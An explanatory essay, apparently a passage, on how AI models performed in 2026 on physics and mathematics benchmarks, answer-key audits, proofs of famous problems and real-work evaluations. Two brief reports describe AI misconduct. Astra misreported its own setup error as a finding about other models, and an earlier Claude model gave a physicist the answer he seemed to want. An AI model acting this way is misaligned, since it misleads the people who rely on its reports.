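Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes formulas hard to grade automatically. The organisers therefore asked for numbers. One contributor asked how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values for the axion's mass and speed and for the properties of the solid, and asked for the rate in two cases. A program can check these rates, and nobody is likely to guess them.

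Five agents attempted every problem once with web search and once without. They received no hints and had a virtual machine with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Most problems had an eight-hour time limit.

| Model | Harness | Solved with web search | Solved without | Average cost with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
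| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

These results separate the effect of the model from that of the harness better than the comparison between December and September does. Astra and DeepSeek both ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Astra solved 22 more problems. Opus 5.5 and GLM both ran in Claude Code, and Opus solved 25 more. The harness can't explain either gap, although each model might have done better in a different harness.

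Some of the weaker models' errors resembled Opus 4.5's reuse of the old jet functions. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas from the earlier paper without adapting them. Astra and Opus 5.5 both got that problem right. But Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, taking the starting conditions from a related paper although the problem specified different ones. It avoided that mistake when it had no web search.

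Astra solved all five problems on scattering amplitudes and every problem in the other areas except one in classical physics. This is some of the best evidence so far that the ability carries over to topics nobody chose for their fit with AI. However, all 50 problems have a definite answer and a known method for reaching it.

Web search made little difference to most scores, even though many problems rely on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. So a model may have memorised the method for solving a problem even though it can't have seen the unpublished answer.

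The problems were also small. With web search, Astra processed about 37 million tokens across all 50 problems, while Schwartz's December project alone took about 36 million. The two totals may count reread text differently, but a typical test problem was clearly far smaller than a paper.

### The errors in the answer key

At a colloquium in September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems. When the full set was ready, Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 percent. According to Raju's account, quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), the organisers looked into the mistakes, and the models, "especially Astra", insisted that the experts' answers were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and in several cases found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's score was 49 out of 50.

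Wrong answers in the key limit how well any model can appear to do. Suppose a share w of the answers is wrong, and a model that really solves a share a of the problems never matches a wrong answer by luck. Its measured score is then about

a × (1 − w).

Raju put Astra's first score in the "late eighties". With 50 problems, that suggests 44 were marked correct, or 88 percent, which would mean that five of the experts' answers were wrong. The share of wrong expert answers, w, would then be 0.1, and even a perfect solver would have scored only 90 percent. Astra's true score of 98 percent gives 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88 percent, which matches the estimated first score.

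The same correction would raise the September score from 60 to about 67 percent, if the problems in use then had the same share of wrong answers. The score would still have risen a lot in a short time. It's hard to say how much of the rise came from newer models, because the collection wasn't complete in September. Ren says the organisers had to make the problems harder each time a new generation of models came out. If so, the rise in the score understates the improvement.

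The organisers investigated answers only where a model disagreed with the key, so they would have missed a wrong answer in the key that Astra also gave. For most problems, the expert and Astra would have had to reach the same wrong number. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because some contributors used AI to help solve their own problems.

Astra persisted, whereas in December Opus 4.5 eventually gave Schwartz the answer he seemed to want. Persistence is useful only if a model also backs down when it is wrong, and with only one real failure, there was little chance to see whether Astra would.

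Andreas Karch, who had failed to get Claude to evaluate Feynman diagrams in May, wrote one of the answers with a subtle error. By November he was giving Astra one of his old papers a day to check, and he told Kagan-Kans that it found something to comment on in pretty much all of them. OpenAI gives him his subscription for free. Checking a finished paper is a different task from doing a calculation, so we can't infer from this whether Astra could have done the calculation that Claude failed to do.

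### The problem nobody solved

In the one problem that Astra missed, the solver is given a picture of a curve and has to find a differential equation that produces it. The equation can't contain time explicitly or any derivative higher than the first, and it can have at most five terms, with round-number coefficients between −1000 and 1000.

Plotting a curve from an equation is routine, but working out the equation from the curve is much harder because the solver sees only the curve. The intended solution also involves some play on the wording of the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data, and may need to bend a rule to do it. None of the five agents solved it, with or without web search.

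Kagan-Kans reasonably calls this problem something of a trick question, but it is one of the few in the set that required the solver to question the terms of the task. Physicists used the same skill when they found the loophole in the textbook argument about gluons.

### How much does 49 out of 50 show?

If the 50 problems were a random sample of similar ones, and Astra's chance of success were the same for each, we could ask which success rates fit the result. For a true rate p, the probability of at least 49 successes is

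p⁵⁰ + 50 p⁴⁹ (1 − p).

The probability of at most one failure falls to 2.5 percent when p is about 0.89, and the probability of at least one failure falls to 2.5 percent when p is about 0.9995. The 95 percent range therefore runs from about 89 to 99.95 percent, which means Astra might fail on anywhere from one problem in nine to almost none.

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the organisers invited people they knew and ran each agent only once in each condition. Some problems were also linked. GLM made a sign error early in a linked set about the electrons in atoms and solids, which spread through the set. This is the main reason it appeared to do worse with web search than without.

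The test also can't reliably rank the best two agents. Astra solved everything that Opus 5.5 solved with web search, plus three more problems. If each of those three had been equally likely to go to either agent, Astra would still have won all three one time in eight, so its lead could be luck. TheoPhysEval was therefore close to saturation when it came out, although it can still separate the weaker models.

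A harder edition would be difficult to make. Raju told Kagan-Kans that people had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and that "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." He doesn't consider setting open research problems an evaluation, because nobody would have an answer to grade against. In a blog post of 14 October, Raju also wrote that contributors to the first set had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project just for the test.

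### The older tests

Earlier tests had suggested that AI was still far from being able to do research-level physics. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* presented 57 new problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. The newest models at the time had improved impressively but still couldn't solve most of the research-level problems.

CritPt, short for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test", is more ambitious. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions contributed 71 unpublished challenges. They also split the challenges into about 190 smaller tasks, to show how far a model gets when it can't finish a full challenge. A conference abstract from the CritPt team, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, describes the full challenges as projects for a junior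 PhD student, which is about the level at which Schwartz placed AI in December 2025. But the abstract also says that even the strongest model, GPT-5, was far from solving full challenges reliably.

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis keeps the public leaderboard, which averages scores over five attempts at 70 of the challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.7 percent, Claude Fable 5 scored 28.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 percent. Sous (2026) noted in *Is Physics Dead?* on 14 September that GPT-6 Astra did no better. Judged by this leaderboard alone, progress seemed slow and had perhaps stalled.

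Humanity's Last Exam gave a similar impression. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this test from expert-written questions in many subjects, with multiple-choice or short answers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each scored about 47 percent on its physics questions. Sous observed that a reader could easily conclude from these scores that the best models got about half of graduate-level physics wrong.

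### The Yale-led audit

These scores didn't match what Sous and his colleagues were hearing from physicists who used the models, so a team from Yale, the trading firm Jump Trading and elsewhere checked six tests by hand. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that some apparent failures came from a faulty question or official answer. In other cases, both were sound, but the grading program had rejected a correct answer. The reviewers counted only the remaining cases as real errors by the model.

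On four of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions, and the official graders marked 250 of its answers wrong. Reviewers attributed 143 of these cases to errors in the question or official answer and 95 to errors in grading. The remaining 12, or 4.8 percent of the 250, were real errors by the model.

The audit worked differently for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and liquids. Official verdicts on individual answers weren't available, so specialists reviewed every question in a subset and fixed the faulty ones where they could. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the corrections.

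| Test | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Faulty questions or keys | Right answers rejected | Real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
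| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

The first three tests draw on existing exercises and exams, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. The other three use original questions written by experts.

One of the faults is that a grader can mark a correct answer wrong. In a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of one ball. The official answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the grader compared how the two expressions were written and gave no credit.

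In another case the official answer couldn't possibly be right. A question in Humanity's Last Exam is about four stars that one observer sees at equal angles to each other. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The solver has to find

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄),

where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4 for the second observer, and so on. The official answer was −√2. But a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom can be negative. Relativity relates this ratio to the same expression for stars 1, 2 and 3, which gives 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The question's author had the right algebra and slipped in the last line.

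Other questions left out information needed to answer them. A CritPt challenge about a grid of interacting spins didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. One PRISM-Physics question gave three possible flight times for an electron, but no distance or speed from which to calculate one.

Humanity's Last Exam had faced such criticism before. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

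### Did the corrections flatter the models?

The reviewers had to make judgement calls. On the first four tests they were physics PhD students, who saw an AI-written preliminary review along with each question. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56. In 22 of these, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. A third review settled each case. Even if all 22 were model errors, and none was among the 12 already counted as such, the total would be 34, or 13.6 percent of the rejected answers. That is almost three times the published share but still a small minority. This estimate doesn't account for cases where the AI's review misled both students, or for possible mistakes on the 54 answers that only one student checked.

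The audit of Humanity's Last Exam deserves more suspicion, because the way it selected questions favours the model. Reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed 86 of them as faulty. They didn't check the questions where the grader had accepted its answer. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an accepted answer to an average of 47.3 percent of 202 questions, or about 96. Afterwards the figure was 78.7 percent of 116, or about 91, so the score rose only because there were fewer questions.

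Removing questions with wrong answer keys is still right, and Ansari and colleagues say the model had solved many of the removed questions correctly. But 79 percent probably overstates how well the model would do on new, sound questions.

CMT-Benchmark is better evidence because reviewers checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed only one. The grading method also stayed the same. The average number of accepted answers rose from about 31 to 43.

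The correction to CritPt is the most striking and the least transparent. The official answers are secret, so each reviewer solved the assigned challenges independently, and the team graded the models against those solutions. Before anyone repaired a question, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6 percent on the 56 challenges the reviewers examined. Most of the jump from 32.3 percent must therefore come from the change in grading and test conditions.

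Differences in tool access can't fully explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in the Yale evaluation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had none, and its score also tripled, from 17.7 to 54.6 percent. The official grading may have rejected many correct answers, as it did on PHYBench. Some of the reviewers' own solutions may also be wrong. Only one person solved each challenge, and reviewers could use AI for help as long as they checked the results themselves. The people who hold the official answers could settle this by releasing the verdict on each question.

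A rough calculation supports the first explanation. If the official grading accepts only a fixed share of correct answers, every model's official score should be about the same fraction of its corrected score.

| Model | Official CritPt score | Corrected score | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% | 0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% | 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 66.7% | 0.35 |
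| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15.4% | 40.3% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4% | 28.2% | 0.19 |

Five of the six ratios are close together. With a ratio of 0.37, even a perfect model would score only about 37 percent on the leaderboard. This would explain why Astra seemed to make no progress, since an improvement from 87.5 to 98 percent in true accuracy would raise the leaderboard score by only about four points. The two sets of scores cover different questions and conditions, so the ceiling could well be somewhat higher or lower.

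Anthropic also had experts correct CritPt, and they changed 31 problem statements. Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1, the model that did the nine-loop calculation, scored 88.4 percent on that version. Anthropic has an interest in high scores, and its questions and grading differed from Yale's, but the two results agree, which makes it less likely that the Yale audit's result was a fluke.

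Some press coverage made the correction look even larger. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) compared scores "as low as 30%" with corrected scores "as high as 94%". The second figure may be the share of CritPt challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once in four attempts (94.4 percent). Comparing the averages, 32.3 and 87.5 percent, is fairer because a physicist with an unsolved problem can't count on knowing which of four answers is right.

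The audit is much better evidence of the models' level in 2026 than of how fast they reached it. Neither Ansari's team nor the organisers of TheoPhysEval tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model from the December project, so its score on the corrected questions could have been anywhere from very low to respectable. The old leaderboard understated progress, but comparing a corrected 2026 score with uncorrected 2025 scores would overstate it.

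### What the models still got wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 questions on the corrected tests in at least three of four attempts each. Ansari and colleagues found some recurring mistakes in its answers to these questions.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a different question. In one case, it had to count the symmetries of each of three diagrams and add the counts. It found the correct counts, 48, 16 and 128, on every attempt, but then added their reciprocals and gave about 0.09 instead of 192.

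It also overlooked special cases. When asked whether a certain material must be a superconductor, it said yes on all four attempts, although the question allowed for a material in which electrons can't move between sites.

The mistake most relevant to research was using a correct result where it didn't apply. On three of its four attempts at one problem, the model used a minus sign that was correct in a paper about a related quantity but wrong for the problem. Opus 4.5 had made the same kind of mistake with the jet functions, and better models seem to still make it, but less often. We can't tell from these 45 cases how Fable 5.1 would have handled the C-parameter, but they suggest that a supervisor would still have had reason to check its work.

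### Beyond the final answer

All of these scores depend on final answers, which are easy to grade, but a model can reach the right number through a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a newer test in which models reproduce and extend theory papers, is based on the premise that numerical agreement doesn't establish that a derivation is valid. First Proof, a comparable challenge in mathematics, relies on people to judge whole proofs.

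The problems are also short compared with a research project. Suppose a project consists of 60 steps, each about a day's work, and an agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of getting through without a mistake is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this is too pessimistic as a forecast. But it shows how agents can score near-perfectly on one-day problems and still do much worse over three months. A forum post, *ai is bad at physics*, describes a test at Peking University where agents tried to reproduce the numerical results of experimental physics papers. They easily answered questions about the methods, but small errors in data analysis and simulation added up, and no agent reproduced the full results of any paper.

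Someone also has to decide what to calculate. Sous gives the example of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field behave as if they carried a fraction of an electron's charge. A direct calculation would have involved far more interacting electrons than any computer could handle. In 1983 Robert Laughlin instead used the symmetry of the electrons' collective state and its behaviour in simple limits to guess a formula for it, and he later won a Nobel Prize for this work. A test question that gave the solver Laughlin's formula would leave out the hard part, which was finding it.

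A physicist has already worked out what to ask by the time a problem is clear enough for TheoPhysEval. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers often find their first question too hard and look for an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current agents aren't good at changing direction like this, and tend to dwell on details that a physicist would find dull when asked to propose problems. The team hasn't measured either weakness, and acknowledges that other researchers may have had different experiences.

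Ansari and colleagues tried something closer to open research by giving GPT-based agents several unsolved problems in theoretical physics. The agents ran in harnesses of a kind that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. By September 2026 they hadn't fully solved any of the problems, and had made considerably less progress than similar agents had in mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved two open physics problems, but in both cases people had already identified which calculation to do.

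## Does the rise extend to other fields and to open-ended research?

If the physics results reflect general capability, AI should have improved just as sharply at work unrelated to amplitudes, including work without an established method or an easy check. If they mostly reflect well-suited tasks, AI should have improved sharply where the method is known and the answer is easy to check, and little elsewhere. The results from 2026 fall somewhere in between. Models improved enormously in mathematics, even on problems nobody knew how to solve, so a known method doesn't seem to be essential. They also improved at work that only people can judge, but they still do most of it below a professional standard.

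### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers the cheapest checks of all. If someone writes a proof as code, a program called Lean can verify every step.

In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. Those problems have known solutions, and talented school students solve them in a few hours. About a year later, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems, in areas from coding theory to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

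On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, and the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most lists of AI successes don't include how many problems were attempted. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

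A 9 percent success rate would be low on an exam, but these were open problems, and the model had little help. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). They took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nobody could have steered the model through thousands of problems the way Schwartz steered Claude through one. But OpenAI chose the problems, so we can infer little from the success rate about problems that are harder to state precisely.

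OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. Those three are less than 1 percent of the roughly 400 papers without code, but that figure includes only the errors people found quickly.

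Lean code isn't an automatic guarantee either. Buzzard recommends four checks when an AI wrote the code:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly different one?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

By mid-November, nobody had systematically run these checks on many of the OpenAI papers. The first check matters most to readers who see only the written paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof.

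Even so, specialists took the release seriously. According to Ren, Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said it had almost flattened his area of research.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark gives a cleaner comparison over time than the corrected physics tests, which have no 2025 baseline. When Epoch launched Tier 4, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). The revision makes the two scores slightly less comparable, but it can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

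Progress was uneven even among easily checked fields. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra, the overall leader, set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

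The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for values of s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to complex values of s, where the points at which it equals zero describe how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes below x can stray from its expected value, to not much more than √x.

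In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

Claude made progress on a problem related to the hypothesis, but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent by combining a recent series of papers with one from 2000, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Only two of the 60 copies developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Anthropic wrote on 10 August that it didn't expect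 these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

| | Summer 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Sumner, not a mathematician | Alpöge, a professional number theorist |
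| Person's part | Setting the challenge and encouraging Claude | Months of repeated work with Claude |
| Result | A better bound on the share of zeros on the line | A proof that they all lie on it |
| Form | A paper, with a Lean version | About 17 million lines of Lean |

This comparison has the same weakness as the one between December and September in physics, because the person changed as well as the result. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which suggests his guidance mattered more earlier on. Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, whose reporting Torres summarises, contrasts the months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence that AI can work alone, but much stronger evidence of what it can contribute to a problem with no established method.

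People could check the proof long before they could understand it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking program Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that the new code proves exactly this statement, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves.

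Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help write a guide to the part about the original hypothesis. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still took thirteen intermediate claims as given, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

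On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

The nine-loop calculation had the two main features that make a task suitable, a published method and an answer that was easy to check. The Riemann hypothesis had only the easily checked answer. A task's suitability seems to depend more on whether anyone can easily check the result than on whether a method already exists.

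### A theory that exists, and the limits of a formal check

Yang–Mills theory is a good test case for work that combines mathematics and physics. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed it in 1954, and it is the basis of the modern theories of the strong and weak forces. Its predictions agree very well with collider experiments. When physicists include fluctuations at ever smaller distances, however, the calculations give infinities. Reliable techniques remove these infinities, but nobody had proved that a consistent mathematical theory lies behind the techniques. Ren compares this to a bridge that has stood for decades without complete engineering calculations.

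In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap. A mass gap means that the lightest particle gluons can form must have mass, even though gluons themselves have none. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved existence in four dimensions for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains gluons but no quarks.

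OpenAI asked a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to examine the proof before its release. A computer could check the logic, so the committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the theorem in the Lean code matched the standard ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first proposed was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

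The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. According to Ren, mathematicians had laid out a rough route in the 1980s, and much of what remained was calculation too painful for people to do. This makes the problem look more similar to the nine-loop amplitude than the Riemann hypothesis is. But if the remaining steps had been routine, someone would probably have finished them in forty years.

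Critics also objected to the description. Some argued that it was an exaggeration to call this half of the solution, because the official wording of the Clay problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI had proved. The mass gap, which explains why the strong force acts only at short range, was still open. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI's October announcement had also gone well beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, to the theory of quarks and gluons and even a unified theory that could describe the Standard Model. On 25 November the committee released the remaining material it had received and marked all of it as unassessed.

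Physicists reacted more calmly than mathematicians. Accelerator experiments had convinced them decades earlier that the theory describes nature, so the proof didn't change what they expected to measure. It's a major result, but its importance is mostly mathematical. It also shows that people still have to decide whether a formally checked theorem is the one they wanted.

### Work that only people can judge

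No program can check whether a research plan is worth following or whether a chart makes its point clear. If models can do such work as well as they solve well-defined problems, there is much stronger evidence that they are generally capable.

Epoch AI tested this on tasks its own staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The model had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Reviewers graded its output by hand, against the standards they apply to people. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

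*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 with an average of 65 percent. A manager would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Yet Fable 5.1 had carried out the nine-loop calculation, and Astra solved 49 of 50 problems on TheoPhysEval. Because the models are the same, the large difference in performance must come mostly from the tasks and the standard people applied to them.

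In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. A researcher should have noticed this and fixed the setup, but Astra reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from but still produced a graph with far too much on it.

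Epoch tested six models in November, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none reached the standard of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

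These scores are low, but they don't rule out progress. If Epoch used the same tasks and grading in both months, the best score rose by 17 points between October and November. Earlier in the year, AI had failed at all three tasks that Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave it from his own job. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing it makes progress look slower than it is.

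A much larger test, the Remote Labor Index, also shows a rise. It consists of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure and says the rise took eight months.

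The newer models also had a better harness, so not all of this increase comes from the models themselves. But Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which was tested in the same round, and that gap is harder to attribute to the harness. Agents did get better at work that doesn't come with a known answer, but they started from a very low level, and the best agent still failed on more than four out of five projects.

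*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The scores above fit this description. The best model went from solving almost no FrontierMath problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months, while on freelance projects it went from failing almost all to failing most in eight months. But if performance on open-ended work keeps improving, part of the gap will close because a model that scores 98 percent on a mathematics test has almost no room left to improve on it.

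The gap may be partly due to how companies train the models. Ren argues that AI improves through repeated attempts with feedback, and that fields such as chess, programming and mathematics have a "referee" that can score every attempt. If so, easy checking both helps a model succeed at a given task and determines which abilities it acquires in training. A model can then become good at a wide range of checkable fields, including ones nobody specifically trained it for, without becoming equally good at deciding what is worth doing. This explanation fits the pattern better than either of the simple ones.

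### Choosing questions in physics

Theoretical physicists already use AI for a lot of calculation. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena has acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year, according to Kagan-Kans. Maldacena uses it partly for calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". In October, the physicist Emre Onur Kahya reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. Claude also found mistakes in the original, though they didn't affect its conclusions.

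Researchers are writing more papers too. From January to October 2026, the main online archive for theoretical high-energy physics received about 30 percent more papers than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the annual increase had never exceeded 8 percent. Ren says many of the new papers are rough and nobody can read them all. Ren also finds no major discovery in physics that AI has led.

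Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, offers one explanation. Most of the work in his field consists of figuring out what to do, and by the time he can start calculating, he may have finished 95 percent of it. Suppose calculation takes up a share f of a project and AI makes it instantaneous. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

For Harlow's 5 percent, the speed-up is a factor of about 1.05, which he would hardly notice. For the tenfold speed-up that Schwartz estimated on the C-parameter project, calculation and other tasks that AI can do would have to make up 90 percent of the work. Both physicists could easily be right about their own research.

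Von Hippel had made a related point in February, in 4 gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026). He wrote that "the best research is not obvious", and doubted the idea that solving quantum gravity is what physicists were always supposed to do and that an AI will come along and do it. Physicists disagree about which problems matter, so a company can't simply train a model to pick the ones they all would.

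Others expect much more. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises an AI start-up called Physical Superintelligence, hopes AI will help physicists build "intellectual skyscrapers", as the industrial age built real ones (Chang, 2026, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, the Russian version of a New York Times article). Michael Brenner, who teaches at Harvard and leads research on AI for science at Google, said there has never been a better time to be a physicist and that he wished he were a graduate student now. Igor Klebanov of Princeton, who also sat on the Yang–Mills committee, has less at stake commercially. His students talk to AI practically around the clock and tell him it is getting smarter fast.

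Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, is keeping her current work quiet because she worries that someone will type the idea into a new model and publish the answer before she finishes. She thinks a model could do the rest of the work, but only once a person has given it the idea.

In fundamental physics, even a model with excellent judgement would also be limited by a lack of data. Marcela Carena, who heads the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told Chang that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Physicists need data to find out whether it does, and for quantum gravity they have almost none. To observe its effects directly, they would need a collider about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. With today's magnets, a collider's energy is proportional to its radius, so this one would need a radius of roughly 450 light-years, compared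 with about 4.3 kilometres for the Large Hadron Collider.

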